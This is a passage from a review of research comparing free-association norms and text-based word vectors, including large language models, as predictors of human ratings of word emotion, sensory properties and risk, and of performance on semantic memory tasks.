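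Most researchers now collect ratings of valence, dominance and arousal, which *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches to evaluation, potency and activity. The match between dominance and potency is the loosest, because some dominance scales measure how strong a thing is and others measure how much in control it makes people feel. A tornado, for example, would rate high on the first kind of scale and low on the second.

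Gregory Murphy, who later wrote the critique of word vectors with Lake, doubted that these dimensions belong in a theory of concepts. He argued in a textbook that knowing that cats meow and have whiskers is more useful than knowing their potency and evaluation. This is true for recognising a cat, but his argument is less convincing for adjectives. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues cite a study in which association data explained about 83% of the variation in valence across 360 adjectives.

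### Two ways to read a rating off a vector

One method estimates a word's rating by averaging the ratings of its k nearest neighbours, which are the rated words whose vectors have the highest cosines with its own. The method leaves out the word's own rating, which can then be used to check the estimate. Suppose, with invented pleasantness ratings from 1 to 9, that the three nearest neighbours of *heartbreak* are *grief* (2.1), *loss* (2.6) and *sorrow* (2.2), which gives an estimate of 2.3. If *romance* (7.3) replaces *sorrow*, the estimate rises to 4.0. The method therefore works only if unpleasant words have mostly unpleasant neighbours.

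The other method is a probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b₃₀₀v₃₀₀

The weights b are the same for every word. Ridge regression, the most common kind of probe in these studies, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₃₀₀²)

over the words in the training set. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, a probe with 300 weights and only 800 training words would fit a good deal of noise.

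The two methods can give different results. For example, each word's vector might have only two numbers, one for its topic, which varies widely between words, and one for its pleasantness, which varies little. A word's nearest neighbours will then share its topic but not necessarily its pleasantness, so their average rating will predict its pleasantness poorly. A probe can still recover the pleasantness exactly by giving the topic a weight of 0. Good predictions from a probe therefore show only that the vectors contain information about feeling, while good predictions from neighbours also suggest that feeling affects which words are close together.

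Van Rensbergen, De Deyne and Storms (2015), in *Estimating affective word covariates using word association data*, compared the neighbour method with a simpler one that needs no ratings, using 3,872 Dutch words from SWOW. For each scale, they took two words for the high end and two for the low end, and scored every other word by how much closer it was to the high pair. The scores correlated .79 with human ratings of valence, .53 with arousal and .59 with dominance. Including the neighbours of the four words raised the correlations to .86, .65 and .69. The neighbour method, which averages the ratings of each word's ten nearest rated neighbours, reached .91, .84 and .85. It improved arousal the most, perhaps because no four words can represent all the ways things are exciting or calm.

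### Dutch and English ratings

In 2018, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues used the neighbour method to compare the Dutch SWOW associations with text. The text corpus contained 79 million words, about three quarters of them from newspapers and magazines. They counted which words were grammatically related, such as subject and object. For each source and rating, they reported the number of neighbours that worked best.

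The table gives correlations with human ratings of 2,831 words. The last two columns show how much each source could explain of the variation that the other left unexplained.

| Rating | Associations | Text | Text's shortfall explained by associations | Associations' shortfall explained by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .91 | .78 | 22% | 2% |
| Arousal | .84 | .73 | 18% | 3% |
| Dominance | .84 | .66 | 26% | 2% |
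| Age of acquisition | .71 | .64 | 17% | 8% |
| Concreteness | .87 | .87 | 6% | 6% |

Adding text data to association data barely improved predictions of valence, arousal and dominance. Text and association data predicted concreteness equally well, but each explained some variation that the other did not.

The researchers then applied the method to the English SWOW data. The correlations for 8,770 words were lower than in Dutch, at .86 for valence, .69 for arousal and .75 for dominance, but the English ratings are less reliable. About 20 people rated each English word, compared with 64 for each Dutch word, and the reliability of the arousal ratings is .69 in English and .97 in Dutch. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the highest correlation they allow, gives .91 for valence, .83 for arousal and .85 for dominance in English, and .92, .85 and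 .86 in Dutch. After this correction, associations predict the emotion ratings about equally well in both languages.

For English, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues compared their results with other teams' published results for text. On an older set of about 950 rated words, associations reached .92 for valence, .74 for arousal and .83 for dominance. Latent semantic analysis of a 12-million-word corpus reached .71, .56 and .60 on nearly the same number of words from that set. PPMI vectors from a 1.6-billion-word corpus did only slightly better on a larger version of the set, at .74, .57 and .62.

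All these text-based vectors came from counting methods. The Dutch corpus was also small, less than a twentieth the size of the one in De Deyne and colleagues' 2016 study. A stronger text model might have narrowed the gap.

### Twenty-six sets of vectors and 292 word properties

In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison, using stronger text models. They assembled ten sets of text-based vectors, ten sets derived from human responses and six from recordings of people reading or listening, such as brain scans and eye tracking. The human responses included free associations from three collections, ratings of how people experience things through the senses, lists of features, and choices of the odd one out among three pictures. To test the vectors, they built psychNorms, a collection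 of 292 sets of word properties in 27 categories. Most are human ratings, but some are word frequencies, grammatical classes or the time people take to recognise a word.

The researchers first measured how similar the sets of vectors were. Within each set, they calculated the cosine between the vectors for every pair of words, then correlated the resulting lists of cosines between sets. The correlation is high if the same words are close together in both sets. They compared cosines because the individual numbers in the vectors don't correspond across sets. The first number in a GloVe vector, for example, is unrelated to the first number in a brain scan.

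The average correlation was .41 between two text-based sets, .22 between two sets from human responses, and .20 between a text-based set and one from human responses. On average, then, sets from human responses were hardly more similar to each other than to text-based sets. Brain-based sets correlated .12 with each other, .09 with text-based sets and .03 with sets from human responses. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the algorithm. As further evidence, they report that of the three closest matches to each set from human responses, 93% also came from human responses. But three of the sets from human responses are versions of the SWOW data, which probably raises this figure.

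The researchers then fitted a probe for each set of vectors and each property. The median share of variance explained was .38 for text and .22 for human responses. For brain data it was −.04, which is slightly worse than predicting the average rating for every word. The .22 covers all the sets from human responses, including some with small vocabularies, so it is not a score for SWOW alone. SWOW with PPMI and compression was the best of these sets.

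Text-based vectors did better partly because they cover more words, which gave their probes more examples to learn from. In a second test, the researchers removed this advantage by using the same words for every set of vectors. They joined the SWOW vectors end to end with text-based vectors and measured how well the combination predicted each property. As a control, they also joined two text-based sets, word2vec and fastText, because two sets of vectors usually predict better than one, whatever they contain.

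The table shows how much more variance human responses explained than text did. The first column of figures compares the best set of each type, and the second compares text plus SWOW with text plus text. Negative figures mean text did better.

| Property | Best set from human responses, minus best text | Text plus SWOW, minus text plus text |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .15 | .08 |
| Arousal | .08 | .07 |
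| Valence | .07 | .05 |
| Goals and needs | .08 | .04 |
| Relevance to bodily action | .09 | .03 |
| Age of acquisition | −.27 | −.04 |
| Familiarity | −.19 | −.04 |
| Recognition of written words | −.18 | −.06 |

SWOW also added more than a second text model did for ratings of specific emotions (.04) and for social and moral ratings (.03). These gains can't come merely from giving the probe more numbers, but they are modest and concentrated in ratings of how people feel about things and what they want from them. Over the full collection, text plus SWOW did better in only 11 of the 27 categories.

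The lead on bodily action in the first column may be partly trivial, because one of the sets from human responses consists of ratings, some of which cover how people use parts of the body to act on things. This doesn't affect the second column, where SWOW is the only set from human responses.

In both the Dutch and the psychNorms results, associations have their largest advantage over text in predicting dominance. A possible reason comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who examined the fixed vectors that Google's Gemma 3 language models use as the starting point for each word. Three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation across the same 28 scales. The first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second ran from *plain* and *slow* to *spicy* and *fiery*, which they describe as vibrancy more than potency. Power may therefore stand out less in text than in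 people's ratings, though vectors from one family of models are weak evidence about text in general.

### Why text came out ahead in German

The German results from 2026 seem to contradict these findings. Aeschbach and colleagues fitted ridge probes to SWOW and fastText vectors, each with 300 numbers per word, and tested them on ratings of valence, arousal, dominance, potency, concreteness, imageability (how easily people can picture something) and age of acquisition. On average, fastText explained 67% of the variance and the SWOW association vectors explained 60%. Combining the two explained 72% and beat either set alone on every rating. But the study had no second text model as a control, so some of that gain may come from doubling the number of predictors.

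The choice of ratings probably explains much of the difference. Aeschbach and colleagues note that fastText's lead seems to come from a subset of the ratings, especially concreteness and age of acquisition. In the psychNorms comparison of the best sets, human responses lead by an average of .10 on valence, arousal and dominance. Adding age of acquisition to the average reduces the lead to less than .01.

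Age of acquisition is also the only rating on which the studies' results directly conflict, since associations predicted it better than text in Dutch. Frequency may explain this, because children tend to learn common words first, and text-based vectors did particularly well in psychNorms on properties related to frequency. A probe can use any frequency information in a vector, whereas the Dutch study used PPMI and the cosine, which reduce the influence of frequency.

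The prediction method seems to matter less for the emotion ratings, since associations predicted them better than text did, both with neighbours in the Dutch study and with probes in psychNorms.

The method may matter more with fastText. The same German associations that predicted ratings less well than fastText here predicted relatedness much better than it did, in a comparison that used cosine similarity instead of a probe. FastText vectors may therefore contain much of what people know about a word without that knowledge determining which vectors are close together. However, the two tests measure different judgments, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

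The amount of text matters too. Van Rensbergen and colleagues describe an early study that classified words as positive or negative by how often they occurred near words such as *good* and *bad*. Its score rose from .61 with 10 million words of text to .83 with 100 billion. The fastText vectors in psychNorms came from hundreds of billions of words, compared with 79 million in the Dutch study. Associations explained 22 percentage points more of the variance in valence than text did in the Dutch study, but only 7 more in psychNorms, as one would expect if more text and better methods recover some of the missing information.

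The German associations came from only 55 people per cue, about half as many as in Dutch and English. Fewer responses make the vectors noisier, which should lower their scores on every rating. This may have contributed to fastText's lead, but the German study didn't vary the number of responses, so it doesn't show how much.

The number of rated words is a less likely cause, because small sets of ratings should, if anything, have favoured the associations. Most of the German ratings cover only about 1,000 words, which makes it harder to train a probe, but predictions from associations seem to lose little accuracy with few examples. With 1,000 rated words, Van Rensbergen and colleagues still reached a correlation of .89 for valence, compared with .91 for the full set. For text, they cite *How useful are corpus-based methods for extrapolating psycholinguistic variables?* (Mandera, Keuleers and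 Brysbaert, 2015), where cutting the rated words from about 12,500 to 1,400 lowered the correlation for valence from .72 to .61.

### How risky people think things are

Predicting how risky people consider something has practical uses, because these judgments influence whether people get vaccinated or accept a new technology. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports a study in which 1,506 people rated how risky or safe they considered various things, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Each person rated about 100 of the 1,004 things in the study. Another 2,360 people answered nine questions that researchers traditionally use to explain such judgments, such as how fatal the consequences are, how much dread the risk inspires and whether people expose themselves to it voluntarily.

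| Predictors | Variance in risk ratings explained |
|---|---|
| BERT | 67.7% |
| word2vec | 71.8% |
| GloVe | 71.9% |
| SWOW | 74.9% |
| GloVe and SWOW | 79.4% |
| Nine survey questions | 81.8% |
| Nine survey questions and SWOW | 91.0% |

SWOW's lead over GloVe is within the margin of error, so associations and text do about equally well on their own. The difference is clearer when models are combined. Pairs of text models explained 74.1% on average, while pairs of a text model and SWOW explained 79.0%.

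The survey questions predictably did best, since asking how fatal something is comes close to asking how risky it is. Yet adding SWOW explained half of the variation that the nine questions had missed. To see what the vectors added, Hussain and colleagues checked whether the survey model's errors were related to other word ratings. Adding GloVe and SWOW together weakened the errors' link with emotion ratings by .09 on average, and with frequency, familiarity and age of acquisition by .17. The vectors therefore added information about feelings, but even more about how common or familiar things are.

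The method can also estimate risk ratings for words that nobody has rated. The researchers applied it to 15,031 BBC headlines by averaging the estimated riskiness of the words in each one. The headlines with the highest averages concerned war, murder and other crime, which is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask people to rate the headlines. An average over single words can't distinguish a headline about the start of a war from one about its end.

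People don't all mean the same thing by *risk*. Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, note that the words closest to *risk* in text-based vectors mainly concern uncertainty and bad outcomes, while common responses in SWOW also include *reward*. However, they used cosines for the text and response counts for SWOW, and cosines tend to favour words of similar meaning, such as *danger*. Their main study gives better evidence that people see a positive side to risk. They asked 1,205 Germans for five associations with *risk*, then five with each of those answers. Threats such as danger and loss made up 37.5% of the direct associations, and a group of mostly positive words, including *money*, *profit* and *fun*, made up 30.4%.

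Women and older people mentioned threats more often, and people who did so described themselves as less willing to take risks. But the associations explained only 2.5% of the differences in self-reported risk taking, or 4.8% together with age and gender. Five answers from one person evidently reveal far less about that person than hundreds of answers from a large group reveal about its average judgment.

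## Whether associations win only because they are themselves human responses

Association-based vectors come from people's responses to words, and so do the ratings that researchers use to test them. According to the circularity objection, this shared origin could explain why association-based vectors beat text-based ones, even if they reflect no more of what words mean. In an extreme case, one group's ratings of 500 word pairs would predict a second group's ratings of the same pairs very well, but would not explain how people make those judgments.

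The objection can mean four largely independent things, so a reply to one may not answer the others. First, associating and rating may involve the same mental processes. Second, some tests contain word pairs that researchers took from free association norms. Third, similar people take part in both tasks. Fourth, association norms describe what people know without explaining how they learned it, whereas a text-based model can serve as a theory of learning.

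### The dispute over naming animals

The most detailed argument about shared processes concerns a task in which people name as many animals as they can in three minutes. They tend to name related animals in bursts, such as several pets and then several African animals, with longer pauses between bursts. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, compared this with the way animals search for food. *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood* uses berry bushes to explain the comparison. The more berries someone has picked from a bush, the longer the next one takes to find, so at some point it is better to look for another bush. Under the marginal value theorem, a rule from biology, the time to leave is when the rate of finding food falls below the average for the whole search.

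The 141 participants roughly followed this rule. They took about 1.2 times their average time per animal to name the first animal in a new burst, and much less than average to name the second. By the last animal before a switch, the time had risen back to about the average. Hills and colleagues tried to reproduce this behaviour with vectors that the BEAGLE method learned from word order and co-occurrence in Wikipedia. The best-fitting model moved between similar animals until no close ones were left, then used word frequency to jump elsewhere. A simpler model that only moved from each animal to a similar one fitted less well.

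Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, questioned whether people need a strategy for switching. They simulated random walks through a network of 5,018 words from the University of South Florida norms. Each walk follows a single route, whereas the calculation behind association-based vectors adds up all chains at once. The walk starts at *animal* and moves to a randomly chosen associate at every step. An animal counts as named when the walk first reaches it, and the number of steps between new animals represents the time between naming them. For example, if a walk goes from *dog* to *cat*, back to *dog* and then to *mouse*, *mouse* is named two steps after *cat*.

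After 2,000 steps, the walks had produced 24 to 43 animals on average, depending on the version, compared with 37 for people. The walks also reproduced the human pattern of pauses, although the program has no rule for when to switch. A random walk based on the BEAGLE vectors did not reproduce that pattern.

Jones, Hills and Todd (2015), in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, replied that the norms already contain the output of a search through memory. Someone who answers *dog* with *cat* has carried out such a search, and naming *cat* after *dog* in a list of animals is nearly the same act. *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* also describes people in naming tasks as retrieving words by association, one after another. Jones, Hills and Todd call building such responses into a model a "Turk problem", after an 18th-century chess-playing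 machine with a man hidden inside. In the extreme case, a model could store people's lists of animals and predict them perfectly without explaining how people produce them.

Abbott and colleagues had also run a walk that used almost nothing from the norms. Its only inputs were a published list of 22 animal categories and a small probability of leaving the current category, estimated from the association network. This walk produced the same pauses, which suggests that the norms mainly contributed the grouping of animals into categories. That grouping is arguably part of what people know about animals rather than a result of how they search. But the researchers used the same categories to identify switches, so it is less surprising that a walk with those categories built in showed the pattern.

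### Animal naming without association norms

If text can produce the same pauses, the random walk's success can't depend on the norms' human origin. Nematzadeh, Miscevic and Stevenson (2016), in *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use*, trained a program on about 480,000 words of speech to children. For each utterance, the program also received features of the things mentioned, such as *reptile* for *crocodile*. They then linked animals whose learned meanings were similar enough and ran random walks with 36 combinations of settings. When the walks ignored the strength of the links, 64% of the combinations matched people in both the number of animals and the pattern of pauses.

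They also turned the BEAGLE vectors into a network by dropping the weaker links. Between 11% and 19% of the combinations then matched people, though none met a stricter criterion for the pause at a switch. These percentages are for settings that had worked best in a wider search. Still, they show that the earlier walk on BEAGLE failed partly because of how researchers had used the vectors. The features for the children's speech also came from WordNet, the hand-made database of kinds, so that network did not come from language alone. *Walking across Wikipedia* reports similar clustering from walks on networks built from Wikipedia and BEAGLE, with a walker that keeps a record of where it has been.

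Avery and Jones (2018), in *Comparing models of semantic fluency*, made the fairest comparison of the two kinds of search by applying both to the same BEAGLE vectors. Both reproduced the pauses, so the researchers tested how well each model predicted the order in which participants had named the animals. They scored the models with

BIC = 2 × NLL + p × log N

where NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a participant's list, p is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. The switching model scored 357 and the random walk 421. For a list of 37 animals, that gap means that the switching model made each name more than twice as probable on average. When the researchers kept the links but discarded their strengths, the scores were almost equal, at 432 and 435.

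This result favours switching, at least when similarity comes in degrees. But neither model used the norms, so the result doesn't settle how much of the search process they contain. Kumar's (2020) review, *Semantic memory*, describes the debate as still open. Kumar also asks whether association networks do well on psychological tasks in general because they reflect the structure of memory or because the tasks resemble free association.

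### Do people rate words by associating?

Rating a pair of words is less like free association than naming animals is, because raters see both words and don't have to come up with either. They may still notice whether one word brings the other to mind, and Vankrunkelsven and colleagues acknowledge that associating and rating share processes. But the plain cosine ignores direct links between two words, so people answering one word with the other doesn't directly raise it. Plain association counts still did clearly better than word2vec in the 2016 comparison. The tasks could overlap in a subtler way, since someone who rates *blood* and *accident* might think of *red* for both, just as participants in the association task did.

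Associations can't have an advantage just because people produced them, since people also produced the text, and writers have to retrieve words from memory too. Other responses from psychological tasks also don't always do as well as associations. De Deyne and colleagues compare their 2021 results with an earlier study that built vectors from features people had listed, such as that a duck has a bill. On the Silberer pairs, these vectors scored .71 for similarity in meaning, against .73 for word2vec and .84 for associations. For similarity in appearance, the scores were .58, .59 and .73. The studies differ in their methods and missing words, so small differences mean little, but feature lists from people evidently don't always do better than text.

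The results for word ratings also suggest that associations don't win only because they are human responses. In Dutch, associations predicted dominance much better than text did, but the two predicted concreteness equally well. In the psychNorms collection, text did better on familiarity and age of acquisition, which are also human ratings. If human responses always predicted other human responses better than text could, associations should have done better on all four ratings.

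This evidence doesn't rule out a narrower version of the objection. People asked how pleasant a holiday is may judge by whatever comes to mind, such as beaches or delayed flights, while judging whether a word is concrete may not require any associations. If so, the shared process would help most with ratings of feeling, where associations have their clearest advantage. In the psychNorms control, adding SWOW to text helped more with these ratings than adding a second text model. Associations therefore contribute something extra, but the control can't show whether it is knowledge or a shared way of answering.

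Tests that involve neither ratings nor free responses would be more informative, but their results so far conflict. Text-based vectors better predicted how people recognise written words, though perhaps because recognition depends heavily on word frequency. In Liuzzi and colleagues' brain scans, associations accounted for the whole match between text-based vectors and brain activity. But the brain-based vectors in psychNorms matched text more closely, on average, than they matched human responses.

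Larger corpora don't settle the question either. In the 2016 study, GloVe stayed well below the random walk even with about 300,000 times as many words as the association data has responses, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the gap. But text would also fall short if associations did better because they share a process with rating.

### Test pairs from association norms

SimLex-999 takes 900 of its 999 word pairs from the University of South Florida norms, which makes it look like the clearest case of a biased test. Its scores don't include association strengths, because other people rated the pairs and were told to ignore mere connection. The choice of pairs can still affect the comparison. Many of the pairs are connected but dissimilar, and text-based vectors do badly on these. But because nearly all the pairs are associated, the test gives little credit for telling associated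 pairs from unrelated ones, which should be easy for a model built from associations.

The simplest check, leaving out SimLex-999, reduces the random walk's average lead over word2vec in the 2016 comparison from about .13 to .11. Rubenstein and Goodenough's 1965 word pairs can't have come from any of the three main English association collections, which are all newer, and the random walk led on those pairs too. The words in the remote triads came from the SWOW cues, but De Deyne and colleagues combined them largely at random, and the random walk still did better than either text model.

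The bias can also favour text-based models. It probably does on MEN, whose compilers used text-based vectors to help choose the word pairs. The researchers could compare the models only on words that had association data, so the scores apply only to the vocabulary the norms cover.

### Similar participants

The comparison is most unfair when the same people supply both the predictor and the judgments, because a text model then has little chance of winning. Jones, Hills and Todd give the example of a study published in 2000, in which people judged sentences such as one where someone uses a newspaper or a matchbook to protect their face from the wind. The researchers used people's ratings of how sensible each sentence was to predict how easily the same people could imagine the scene, and compared the result with latent semantic analysis.

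The association studies mostly avoid this problem because other teams collected many of the ratings years before SWOW gathered its English responses. The two groups of participants may still be similar in ways such as age, education or culture. If that similarity were the main source of the advantage, older norms from different groups should do much worse. The table compares average correlations in the 2016 study for norms with only one response per person.

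| Responses | Participants | Counts with PPMI | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Mostly British students, 1968–1971 | .65 | .74 |
| South Florida | Mainly Florida students, from 1973 | .65 | .77 |
| SWOW, first response only | Online volunteers, from 2011 | .67 | .78 |

The collections cover different words, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but replacing recent volunteers with students from decades earlier lowers the walk's scores by only a few hundredths, and they stay above word2vec's .69. Having similar participants therefore seems to explain little of the walk's advantage. The plain counts from single responses have no advantage over word2vec.

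All three groups consist largely of educated English speakers, so these figures can't rule out a broader cultural match. Such a match helps predict the average judgment of educated English speakers, and is a problem only if researchers claim to have measured meaning for everyone.

### Prediction and explanation

Critics are right that associations don't explain learning. Text-based models such as BEAGLE and word2vec specify how each new sentence changes a word's vector, and researchers can check whether people learn in a similar way. But as Kumar points out, the response *ostrich* to *emu* doesn't show how the two became connected in memory. Jones, Hills and Todd regard free association as behaviour that psychologists need to explain, and cite earlier work in which the structure of actual language predicted children's early word learning better than association norms did.

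In 2021, De Deyne and colleagues used their association model as a baseline for what people know, against which to measure text-based models. They don't present it as a theory of learning. This use is reasonable because a theory of learning has to account for what people end up knowing. If text-based vectors lack emotional information that associations contain, a theory in which people learn only from the distribution of words is incomplete, or its learning method is too weak. The comparison can identify such a gap without explaining how people fill it. But it would mislead if the gap came from how people answer questions instead of from what they know.

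Text-based models often leave out part of the explanation too. Jones, Hills and Todd complain that researchers build elaborate models of learning and then predict judgments with a cosine, which doesn't explain how people judge. Networks also don't have to be built from human responses. *Graphical vs. Spatial Models of Distributional Semantics* presents one that learns from a corpus and can capture indirect relations between words. *A Critical Review of Network‐Based and Distributional Approaches to Semantic Memory* discusses how far the two approaches overlap.

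Many uses of association data don't depend on this dispute. A program that estimates how people will react to a word can use whatever predicts their reactions, provided that someone tests it on new words and new people. Associations may also help train an AI model to make more human-like connections, whether or not people learned those connections from language. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claims that people store meanings as a network of associations or rate words by a random walk through that network.

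### An experiment to separate process from meaning

Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching people about invented animals, because they would then control both what participants know and what comes to mind. Suppose everyone studies pictures and short descriptions of 60 such animals. For some randomly chosen pairs, participants practise answering both names with the same unrelated word, such as *ladder*, after being told that a computer picked it at random. For other pairs, participants learn in separate lessons that each animal is poisonous, and they never see the two names together.

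One group then gives free associations to the names, and a second group rates how related the animals are. A third group makes choices that require no words or ratings, such as which of the other animals to avoid after watching one poison somebody.

Both kinds of training should bring the association-based vectors of the paired animals closer together, because each gives the pair a shared response, *ladder* or *poison*. If associations predict ratings mainly because both tasks draw on whatever comes to mind, participants should also rate the *ladder* pairs higher, even though the training gives them no new reason to avoid one animal because of the other. If associations predict ratings because both reflect what people know, ratings of the *ladder* pairs should hardly change, while the poisonous pairs should become closer in both ratings and choices.

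The result would probably be a mixture. Researchers could estimate how much the shared process contributes by comparing the rise in ratings for *ladder* pairs with the rise for poisonous pairs, keeping the shared responses equally frequent in both. Some participants might take the practice as a hint that the animals belong together, whatever the researchers told them. To measure this, the researchers could show another group which animals share a practice word, without having them do the practice.

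## What large language models recover from text

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word or word fragment, usually from far more text than word2vec or GloVe used. They should recover much of the emotional and sensory information that the older vectors lacked if it is in text but rare or hard to extract, but should fail at any size if nobody has put it into words.

Researchers look for this information by reading the vectors inside the model, asking it to rate words, or asking it for associations. The results can disagree. Vectors may contain information that has no effect on the model's answers. Asking the model to rate how strongly people experience a lemon by taste names the relevant property, so it can bring out information that other questions don't. Asking for associations doesn't name a property, so the answer also depends on which of many suitable words the model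 makes most probable. People show a similar gap between what they can report and what they volunteer. In a study by Kamath and colleagues, people writing captions rarely mentioned what was absent from a photograph until the instructions asked for it.

### Reading a model's vectors

A language model starts with one fixed vector for each word or fragment, then changes it layer by layer to fit the surrounding text. Researchers can look for valence in these vectors with a probe, or by building a direction from two opposites. Subtracting the vector for *cruel* from the vector for *kind* gives a direction d, and any other word w then has the score

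score = (w · d) / |d|

In an invented example with two numbers per word, *kind* is (3, 1) and *cruel* is (−1, 1). Subtracting *cruel* from *kind* gives the direction d = (4, 0). Projected onto d, *holiday* at (2, 5) scores 2 and *funeral* at (−2, 5) scores −2. Their scores have opposite signs, although the cosine between the two words is .72 because they share a large second number.

Kozlowski and colleagues analyzed Gemma 3's starting vectors and found that valence stood out clearly but power did not, which suggests that real models contain such directions. Valence is therefore available before the model has processed any context.

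*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses valence ratings of 13,915 words but leaves out arousal and dominance, or power, partly because researchers often treat valence as the most significant of the three. Leaving out dominance is unfortunate because that is the rating on which associations outperformed text by the widest margin.

Vectors from later layers are harder to interpret because a word has a different vector each time it occurs. Researchers have to combine these into one vector per word, which can distort estimates of similarity, as Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) warn in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*. Giving the model each word on its own avoids this step but removes the context that the model learned to use, which may have lowered BGE-M3's performance in the German comparison. To show that the model relies on a direction they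 have found, researchers would also have to shift a word's vector along it and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

### Asking for ratings

Ratings are easier to compare with human data. Researchers give the model the instructions that people received, one word at a time, and correlate its answers with people's average ratings. The single most probable answer is often too coarse, since a great many words would tie at 4 on a five-point scale. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to the method, prefer to weight every possible answer by its probability. If a model gives 3 a probability of .1, 4 a probability of .5 and 5 a probability of .4, the estimate is

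.1 × 3 + .5 × 4 + .4 × 5 = 4.3

Without any extra training on ratings, their estimates of how familiar English words are had a rank correlation of .8 with people's.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the emotional qualities of pictures and words much as people do. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that its ratings of photographs correlated with human ratings at .89 for valence and .81 for arousal. Results for a standard list of emotional words were similar. Repeated ratings from GPT-4o varied less than ratings from different people did.

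*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' word ratings with people's ratings from two large collections. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, matched people best overall. The models generally agreed with people more on valence, arousal, concreteness, imageability and familiarity than on dominance and how masculine or feminine a word seems. Model size can matter a great deal. On a concreteness scale from 1 to 7, people gave *bicycle* 6.8 and *bid* 3.4. GPT-4o gave them 7 and 3.0, while Meta's much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave them 4.7 and 4.5.

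*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reports 74.9 million ratings from ten more recent models that anyone can download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each model rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times per word. The models' average correlations with human ratings ranged from .48 to .67. These averages are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's higher scores, because they cover humour, morality, gender and five senses as well as valence, arousal and concreteness, and leave out dominance. The researchers also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, which may have lowered the scores.

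Their main interest was in how the models differ from one another. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word part is what all ten models' ratings have in common, such as rating *grief* as unpleasant. The model part is a model's general tendency to give high or low numbers. The model × word part is a model's unusual rating of a particular word, and the noise is whatever changes from one repetition to the next. The model × word part accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in valence but 22.6% in arousal. Some of the disagreement on arousal might come from the scale, which ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, as in the original human study. If a model sometimes treated high numbers as more exciting, its ratings of many words would seem unusual.

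A model's deviations from human ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations. Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that the ratings partly reflect tendencies specific to each model and are not just noisy approximations of human judgments.

Models can also rate how similar two words are. The guide by Conde and colleagues describes an earlier study by its coauthor Sean Trott, in which GPT-4 consistently rated opposites as too similar. Text-based vectors have the same weakness. GPT-4's ratings also agreed with people's less well for concrete pairs than for abstract ones. This could be because text conveys too little about what things look like, but a single model's errors can't establish the cause.

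### Taste, touch and movement

Language models fall short most clearly when rating how people experience things through their senses and bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 concepts. PolyU, the Hong Kong university that led the work, lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Agreement was highest for properties that don't involve the senses or movement, lower for sensory properties, and lowest for properties related to movement, such as how much people use their hands or feet with a thing.

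In Conde and colleagues' comparison of eight models, correlations with human ratings were also much lower for touch, hearing, taste, smell, sight and sensations inside the body than for most other ratings, even with GPT-4o.

Text may contain this information even when a model fails to reproduce it. In one of the researchers' examples, people rated *lemon* 4.45 for taste on a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, and Google's Gemma 2 9B rated it 0.01. Any large collection of text contains recipes and descriptions of sour lemons, so Gemma's rating is much more likely to reflect a problem with the model or the way the researchers prompted it than a gap in its training text. Other low scores could have the same cause.

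If the information missing from text is visual, training on images should help, but the evidence conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on both images and text agreed better with people on visual properties. In the comparison of eight models, those that accept images did no better on the sight ratings than the others. Neither result isolates the effect of images, because the models also differ in size and training text.

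### Could models have read the answers?

Psychologists publish their ratings as downloadable tables, so a model's training text may include them. If it does, a high correlation with those ratings may be little evidence of how the model would rate a word that isn't in the tables. Conde and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies can rule out this exposure for commercial models, or for downloadable ones whose training data are secret.

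Their guide suggests three checks. Researchers can search the training data of a fully open model for the ratings. They can test the model on new ratings, ideally ones they collected themselves, or at least ones published after the model's training ended. Or they can use methods for detecting whether a model has seen a particular string of text, although these can miss strings it has seen.

The models are unlikely to have produced the results so far by copying whole tables. A model that had memorised the tables should reproduce them almost perfectly, but the average correlations in *Machine individuality* reach only .67. Models also do badly on sensory ratings, even though tables of these are freely available and cover nearly 40,000 words. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out, especially for valence. One of the lists used to test GPT-4o dates from 1999, so the web may contain many copies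 of it.

One of Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models, OLMo 3.1 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data. Someone could search the data for the rating tables, then compare the model's accuracy on words in those tables with its accuracy on newly rated words.

The SWOW responses are online too, so the same problem arises when researchers ask models for associations.

### The LLM World of Words

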